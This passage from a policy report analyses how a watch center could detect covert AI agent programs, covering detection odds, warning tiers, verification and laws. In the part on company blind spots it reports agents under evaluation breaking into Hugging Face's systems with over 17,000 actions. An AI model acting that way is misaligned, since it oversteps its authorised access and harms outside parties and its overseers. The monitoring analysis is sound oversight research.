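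A large program also has many potential witnesses. According to Mulligan, many people who work on AI have doubts about what they are doing, and some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. An intelligence officer could appeal to such a person more easily than to a Soviet soldier preparing for an invasion. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find records even if everyone refuses to talk.

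Past cases give reason for caution about expecting leaks, however. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, along with missile regiments and tanks. Grabo reports that not even a rumor of these movements reached the West from inside the Soviet Union, and that they were discovered only through the ships and the activity in Cuba. When East Germany closed the border in Berlin in August 1961, Western intelligence had better sources there than anywhere else in the communist world. Analysts expected a leak, but none came. A covert agent program with one site and a few hundred carefully chosen staff might stay equally secret.

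A program's duration helps analysts most if each month brings a new chance to detect it. If they have a 5 percent chance of detecting a program in any month, and the months are independent, they have a 71 percent chance of detecting it within two years. Attack preparations that last only one month would give them a 5 percent chance.

The true chance of detection is likely to be lower than 71 percent, because a site that is well hidden in January will probably be well hidden in February too. False alarms also accumulate. If a law-abiding organization has a 1 percent chance of being flagged each month, about 21 percent of such organizations will be flagged at least once in two years, or more than 200 of the 995 in the earlier example. Long observation works best when analysts keep clearing the innocent organizations and look for new kinds of evidence about the rest.

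### Where optimists and skeptics disagree

Baker and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers, outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified with their six verification methods. But they warn that violators could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think a serious effort could make rules on AI in data centers verifiable within a few years, but they see technical and political barriers to verifying other AI activities. MIRI is similarly confident about exposing scattered training networks.

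Koopmanschap and Barten are more skeptical because they concentrate on what inspectors have not found. They argue that if a state can hide enough chips, even perfect controls elsewhere cover only the chips it declares. But they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. They do not examine legal and commercial obstacles, which could make enforcement harder than their technical analysis suggests.

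Much of this disagreement is about the size of the program. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and MIRI's claim concerns tens of thousands of sites. Neither shows that inspectors could find a small team adapting an existing model. The optimists may be right about large training projects and the skeptics about small agent programs. Which case matters more for a tools-only rule depends on how many chips a dangerous agent program needs, and that number is uncertain and probably falling.

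Daley is skeptical for a different reason. He thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, because the same data that reveal a forbidden training run can also expose a country's military projects or a company's methods. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rivals to demand even closer monitoring. Technical progress alone can't end this cycle, although methods that disclose less could slow it.

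Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were meant to help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

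## How an AI watch center would work and how much time it would have

No watch center for covert agent programs appears to exist, since no agreement yet forbids such programs. A future center could follow the weekly routine of the Cold War Watch Committee, but it would use different evidence and might have only a few months to act on it.

### From a discrepancy to a warning

The center would rely mainly on chip records, satellite images, company disclosures, whistleblowers' reports and national intelligence. Records and images would arrive on a schedule, while a useful whistleblower might appear once in several years. A duty officer would log each unusual report by date. A screening team would then check whether it repeated an earlier report, identify the site or organization it concerned, and consider what lawful activity could explain it.

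Suppose chip records show that 6,000 H100 equivalents sold to a leasing company never reached a declared site. The screeners would probably suspect bad bookkeeping and ask the company for its records. Three weeks later, a former employee says the company has been paying accountants, lawyers and engineers to write tasks that take several days. Each report is weak evidence alone, but they come from unrelated sources and concern the same company. The screeners would request satellite images of the company's buildings and put the case on the agenda for the next weekly meeting.

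At the meeting, specialists in chips, AI training and the country concerned would compare at least three explanations: a covert agent program, some other undeclared use of the chips, and an honest mistake. They would give each a probability and write down what evidence would change their minds. Bargaining over shared wording often weakened the Watch Committee's conclusions, so members who disagreed could record their own probabilities instead.

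The meeting could then issue one of three notices, loosely based on Patton's grades of warning.

| Notice | What it means | Who receives it | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A discrepancy has no good explanation yet. | Inspectors and intelligence collectors | Request records and new images |
| Conditional warning | A covert program is a serious possibility, and the notice names the events that would make it more or less likely. | Agency heads and the officials who manage the agreement | Inspect at short notice and prepare further steps |
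| Full warning | A covert program probably exists. | Heads of government | Apply penalties set out in the agreement |

These notices express confidence that a violation exists, whereas the 0-to-5 scale for loss of control describes how badly AI systems are behaving. The center could require a named official to acknowledge every warning and reply within, say, 72 hours. The official might decide to do nothing, but analysts would at least know that someone had read the warning.

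### A national office, a joint body or a council

A national office could use secret sources that no government would share with a rival. The United States already has a body that might take on this work. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House had unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's position gives the force a direct route to the intelligence agencies.

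But the force also has other duties. It has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Two senators have urged Clayton to address AI safety and cybersecurity threats comprehensively, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. An office with such broad duties could easily neglect a slow search for hidden programs, much as earlier watch centers gradually turned to current events. A rival would also have little reason to trust an American accusation based on secret evidence.

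A joint technical body would have more credibility with both sides. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would receive authenticated records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could request managed access, an inspection under rules that protect unrelated secrets. But governments would hesitate to give such a body their best intelligence, because the accused state would have staff there and might identify the source.

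A third possibility is a council of AI laboratories and officials. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion article published in August, proposes that the American government convene one every week. Its author led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, and is therefore Jen Easterly. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses, new capabilities, and intelligence about Chinese and other foreign developers.

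The council would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence and ask what the government should do if it were true. After each meeting, it would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, what remained unknown and practical steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would require no new agency or law, and cites an earlier program in which competing technology companies shared sensitive information about cyberattacks with the government.

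The proposal would give a watch center technical knowledge that intelligence officers often lack. Company engineers could explain, for example, whether an unusual order for servers was consistent with ordinary software testing. But Easterly designed the council mainly for dangerous AI behavior and new capabilities. Under a tools-only rule, the council's members would include companies with a commercial interest in how strictly governments enforced the rule, and one of those companies might be breaking it.

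Companies may also fail to notice what their own systems are doing. Easterly describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realize that the agents were its own.

Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a center where government and companies would combine information about AI threats. Her main concern is misuse, especially in biology, where companies may not know what hostile groups are seeking because the relevant intelligence is highly classified. A watch center would have a similar problem, since an engineer can't recognize a suspicious customer without being told what to look for.

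National offices could collect secret evidence and decide when to request an inspection, and the joint body could establish what was at the site. Company engineers could advise both without voting on warnings. This would work only if each government were willing to reveal enough evidence to justify an inspection.

### What current laws and proposals would supply

The SAFE AI Act would provide some of the most useful evidence about known American companies. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November 2026, and by 4 December the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The outline also calls for incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,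 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

An evaluator inside a company might see tests of how long a model can work alone, or an order for practice environments covering many professions. Outsiders would probably miss both. But most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, the evaluators would probably not arrive until July 2028.

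Two rival proposals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would use independent verification organizations instead of having the government test models directly. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures on research done by AI systems, including estimates of work done without human review. Those figures would be relevant to one of the most difficult indicators on the list, an organization that produces far more research than its staff could. The bill would also direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

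California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

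Access alone may not make these reports comparable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies might therefore both report "no autonomous behavior" to a watch center, one after a week of tests and the other after an hour.

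Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact." EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. As of early December, other governments had not adopted it.

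These measures mainly cover organizations that governments already know about. A secret state program would not file an incident report or admit an evaluator. The disclosures could still reduce false alarms by showing what lawful agent work looks like and explaining some suspicious purchases. The picture may be incomplete even for lawful companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned after the Hugging Face incident that policymakers might be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg."

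The main proposals also do not create the worldwide chip register that a search for hidden clusters would need. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about allegations that its chips had reached China through the firm Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. A register that relied on sellers' assurances could lead to similar disputes.

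### How much time a center would have

A warning is useful only if governments can still act on it. For a covert agent program, this means:

**time to detect + time to deliberate + time to respond < time to build a usable agent**

The time a center has to detect a covert program starts with the program's first step that outsiders could observe. If the center has a 10 percent chance of detecting the program in any month, and the months are independent, its chance of missing the program is 81 percent over two months (0.9 × 0.9) and about 28 percent over twelve. The center therefore has about a 72 percent chance of detecting the program within a year.

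Detection in the last week would leave no time to respond. The last column of the table assumes that governments need one month to deliberate and three to inspect the site and stop the work.

| Months the program needs | Chance of detection before it finishes | Chance of detection at least four months before |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 19% |
| 12 | 72% | 57% |
| 24 | 92% | 88% |

Fewer than half of the detections of the six-month program would come in time. If governments halved their delay to two months, the chance of timely detection would rise from 19 to 34 percent. If better sources raised the monthly chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent, the chance of timely detection would rise to only 28 percent.

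For a two-year program, however, better sources would help more than faster decisions. Better sources would raise the chance of timely detection from 88 to 96 percent, while faster decisions would raise it only to 90. Governments that expect short programs should therefore put more effort into arranging inspections in advance.

In this example, a program that takes less than four months would always finish before the response, however good the center's sources were. A small team that turned a permitted model into an agent by adding software could easily finish that quickly. In such a case, controls on the models and defenses against what the agents might do would be more useful than warning.

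### When the months are not independent

The 10 percent chance may also be an average across very different programs. Suppose half of all programs are careless, with a 19 percent chance of detection each month, and half are well hidden, with a 1 percent chance. The average in the first month is still 10 percent, but over time the center detects far fewer programs than it would if each had a 10 percent chance.

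| Months of searching | All programs equally detectable | Half careless, half well hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 39% |
| 12 | 72% | 52% |
| 24 | 92% | 60% |

After a year, the center has probably found the careless programs. About 92 percent of the programs still undetected are well hidden, so another year of the same search adds little. The center would do better to try a different method, such as offering rewards to whistleblowers if it had relied on satellites.

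The chance of detection may also fall as a program advances. Satellite images reveal the most during construction, so a center that missed that stage could not make up for it with another year of images of the finished building's roof.

### Information that comes too late

Daley argues that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning." Inspectors can shut down a data center, but they may never know whether they have found every copy of the model's weights. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences.

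The argument is strongest for models that are dangerous even in small numbers. If the violator needs thousands of agents to gain a serious advantage, it also needs the chips to run them, and late detection may still let governments limit the program. They could search for the operating site, cut off its supply of chips or strengthen their defenses. But they would have lost their best opportunity and would face a state that might already be using the agents.

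Detecting a program earlier usually requires more access, which exposes more secrets. Even a simple series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. Daley adds that a rival could keep the data and learn more from them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

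Daley proposes "filterability" as a safeguard. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

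Filterability conflicts with warning analysis, because analysts often understand a report only after comparing it with older ones. If inspectors must delete their data after a month, analysts may be unable to connect a discrepancy in March with another in September. As a compromise, inspectors could delete the detailed records but keep a dated note of each unexplained discrepancy. Both governments would have to agree on what the notes could contain.

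### Who decides how much evidence is enough

Analysts can estimate how likely a violation is, but political leaders have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley draws this distinction from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulty of building the cavity and hiding the work. The physics limited the range of reasonable answers but did not settle how much risk was acceptable.

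AI negotiators would have similar disputes about how large a hidden project the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to be about real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement by demanding certainty. Independent tests could help negotiators tell the two kinds apart, if both sides trusted the testers.

The evidence required should also depend on the response. Suppose a short-notice inspection does 1 unit of harm if there is no program but prevents 50 units if there is one. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability of a program exceeds about 2 percent. If suspending trade does 20 units of harm when there is no program and prevents the same 50 when there is one, the threshold is about 29 percent. These values are invented, and rival governments would disagree about the real ones, but the calculation shows why it would be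 a mistake to use a single standard of proof for every response.

The response to an uncertain warning should therefore take little effort, be reversible and be likely to produce better evidence. Inspection meets all three conditions, although frequent inspections could become a form of harassment or spying. Daley suggests closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as examples of graduated consequences, and wants the parties to define in advance what counts as a serious breach. The parties could also agree that a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, so the accused state could not block it alone.

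In a small example of improvised enforcement, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic objected that the government's reason was a narrow way of getting around the models' safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides invented the rules as they played, without a shared account of the facts. Two rival states that disagreed for 18 days over a suspected agent program would have much less reason to trust each other than Anthropic and the government had.

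### Whether AI could help the analysts

AI could also make a watch center faster. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, identified two promising uses: tracking more indicators with more data, and quickly working out possible outcomes after a sudden event. They found that no system could yet predict international crises consistently, because such crises are rare, the records are inconsistent, and individual leaders can act impulsively or hide their intentions.

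Balakrishnan and colleagues also cite two apparent successes. The company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the American military's Raven Sentry system predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. They expected the technology to change quickly, so their April 2025 judgment may already be out of date.

These successes are only weak evidence that AI could find secret programs. An invasion becomes public once it happens, so analysts can check whether the forecast was right. A watch center might never learn whether a suspicious site contained agents, so it would have few chances to check whether its software was well calibrated.

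AI would probably be more useful for sorting records. It could compare millions of chip sales with customs documents, translate job ads, or find two company names that share an address. An analyst could check each result against the original documents. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly recommend using several models to assist analysts and treating the models' output as data to compare, not as finished intelligence.

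Screening software could produce more leads than analysts can investigate. If it screens 100,000 records a week and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it produces about 1,000 false leads. Ten analysts who can each investigate 20 leads a week would cover only 200. If they chose at random, they would have about a one-in-five chance of investigating any given genuine lead. Reducing the error rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 100 false leads, which the same staff could handle.

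Language models can also produce any number of convincing answers to Easterly's question about the most dangerous plausible explanation. A council that received 50 such scenarios a week might miss the one backed by real evidence, or become alarmed by how many there were. The center could require each scenario to cite its original sources and name an observation that would distinguish it from an innocent explanation. It should also count several AI summaries of one rumor as a single report.

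A tools-only rule would limit how far the center could automate this work. It would allow a program that flags discrepancies in chip records, which is a tool, but forbid a general agent that chose its own suspects, searched the internet and questioned informants without direction.
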